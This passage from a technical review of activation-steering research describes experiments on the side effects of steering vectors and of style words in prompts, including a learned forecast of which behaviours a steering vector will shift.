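Vectors with the same trait score also didn't have the same effect on the model's output. The researchers added a perpendicular vector as long as the original and measured how far the scores of all possible next tokens moved. In Qwen, this addition moved them 85 to 105% as far as the original steering had, and in Llama 54 to 84%, although the classifiers' formality and truthfulness scores changed little.

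In response, the paper reports that swapping the original vector for a random one of equal length changed the output even more. Geometry alone predicts this. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so replacing one with the other is a larger step than adding a perpendicular vector of length 1. If a model responded equally to all directions, the ratio of the change from adding to the change from replacing would be $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. Qwen's ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were between 0.47 and 0.68, which does suggest that it responds less to some directions than to others.

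The argument gives good reason not to treat a change in the steering vector's direction as proof of changed behaviour. The measurements also suggest that two wordings that steer the target behaviour equally well may still have different side effects.

### Effects on behaviours nobody meant to steer

Researchers have to measure many behaviours at once to find such effects. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, used a list of 67 behaviours, from asking for clarification to strictness of refusal. For each behaviour, they wrote about 50 pairs of prompts in a shared template, with one prompt expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. In each of three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, between 47 and 52 of the resulting vectors reliably changed the behaviour they targeted.

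The researchers then steered with each working vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, and a separate model scored every response on all 67 behaviours. They measured a vector's side effect on another behaviour as the change in that behaviour's score as the strength increased. Between 33% and 50% of the combinations they tested showed a clear effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The typical size was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. In a small test, random directions moved scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

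A single axis, from terse to elaborate responses, explained about 64% of the variation in these effects. Vectors at the elaborate end increased initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching, and reduced minimal answers and punchy copy.

This looks like the length component in the honesty example, so Ong and colleagues checked whether the judge was simply giving longer responses higher scores. They measured the relationship between length and score on unsteered responses and removed it, but the pattern remained just as dominant. Response length explained at most 19% of the side effects. However, a vector's position on the axis correlated at about 0.93 with how much it lengthened responses, because the vectors changed how much the model elaborated and the extra length came with that.

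The elaboration could come from the pairs. A prompt written to express helpful behaviour may tend to call for a fuller answer than one written to suppress it. It could also come from the models, if they represent initiative, explanation and examples in overlapping ways whatever the wording. Ong and colleagues ran three checks for artefacts of how they wrote their prompts:

- Random directions had almost no effect, so the scores do not react to just any disturbance.
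- Similarity between the written definitions of two behaviours explained only a few percent of the side effects.
- Similarity between two behaviours' scores on unsteered text didn't predict the side effects of new vectors.

These checks make it unlikely that the judge or the list of behaviours created the pattern. They don't distinguish between the two explanations of the elaboration, because the researchers didn't rewrite the contrast pairs and recompute the vectors.

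The experiment also gives a reason not to judge a rewording by cosine similarity alone. Similarity between two vectors explained at most 23% of the side effects, and similarity to a refusal vector did not predict the effect on refusal. Because similarity is the same in both directions, it can't capture side effects that differ by direction. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made responses disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with clear effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases.

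Ong and colleagues therefore built a forecast that, like the predictors of unlearning damage by Su and colleagues, needs no intervention on the model. From ordinary responses, they learned a matrix $W$ that estimates how activations at the steering layer develop by a later layer, and a vector $r_j$ that recognises behaviour $j$ there. The forecast effect of vector $v_i$ on that behaviour is the overlap

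$$\langle W v_i, r_j\rangle.$$

The forecast predicted the right direction for 68 to 78% of the tenth of effects it ranked as largest, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Plain cosine was right for 66 to 75% of its own top tenth, which is not distinguishably worse, but the forecast was better at ranking a vector's full set of effects. Knowing which behaviours usually react strongly predicted the size of an effect better than the forecast did.

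The forecast takes a finished vector as input, so a developer could run it on vectors from several wordings of the same pairs to choose which to test first, though it can't replace the test. The scores also depend heavily on the judge model, which closely matched one human rater on only four of fifteen behaviours.

### What a request for brevity brings with it

Single words in ordinary prompts also have side effects, which suggests that some side effects come from the model's own associations. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took 12 style words from a survey of 127 papers on conversational agents. They asked three models to be concise, friendly, expert and so on, and had a judge compare each response with one written without the request. A score of 50% means no difference.

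Concise responses seemed more expert than neutral ones in only 25.6% of comparisons and more helpful in 23.2%. "Efficient" also made responses much shorter, but those responses seemed more expert in 37.8% of comparisons and more helpful in 33.8%. So two words that a developer might treat as synonyms can have noticeably different side effects. Overall, "detailed", "outgoing" and "expert" usually made responses longer, while "concise" and "efficient" usually made them shorter.

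The researchers also tried to repair the damage with steering vectors, which they computed from pairs of styled and neutral responses. When they asked a Llama 3 model to be concise and added the vector for "expert", its expertise score rose from 28% to 66%, but its conciseness score fell from 81% to 37%, which made it seem less concise than a model given no style request. Asking for both styles without the vector scored higher on both, with 71% for expertise and 48% for conciseness.

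One would expect this from a vector whose positive texts are longer than its negative ones. Requests for expertise tend to lengthen responses, so the positive texts in the "expert" pairs were probably longer, and adding the vector would then work directly against brevity. Cho and colleagues did not compute a vector from pairs of equal length, so some of the conflict may instead come from expertise itself, which often shows in qualifications and detail.

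A revised version of the study used the same requested response length in the styled and neutral conditions, but side effects remained. Requests to be friendly made responses less professional in several settings, apparently because the models added warm words, reassurance and offers of further help. Adding a vector for the suppressed style recovered an average of 19 percentage points of that style but lowered the requested style by 22. Matching the length of contrast pairs should remove one unwanted difference, but the writer would also have to look for stock warm phrases, extra caveats and other habits that can differ between responses of equal length.
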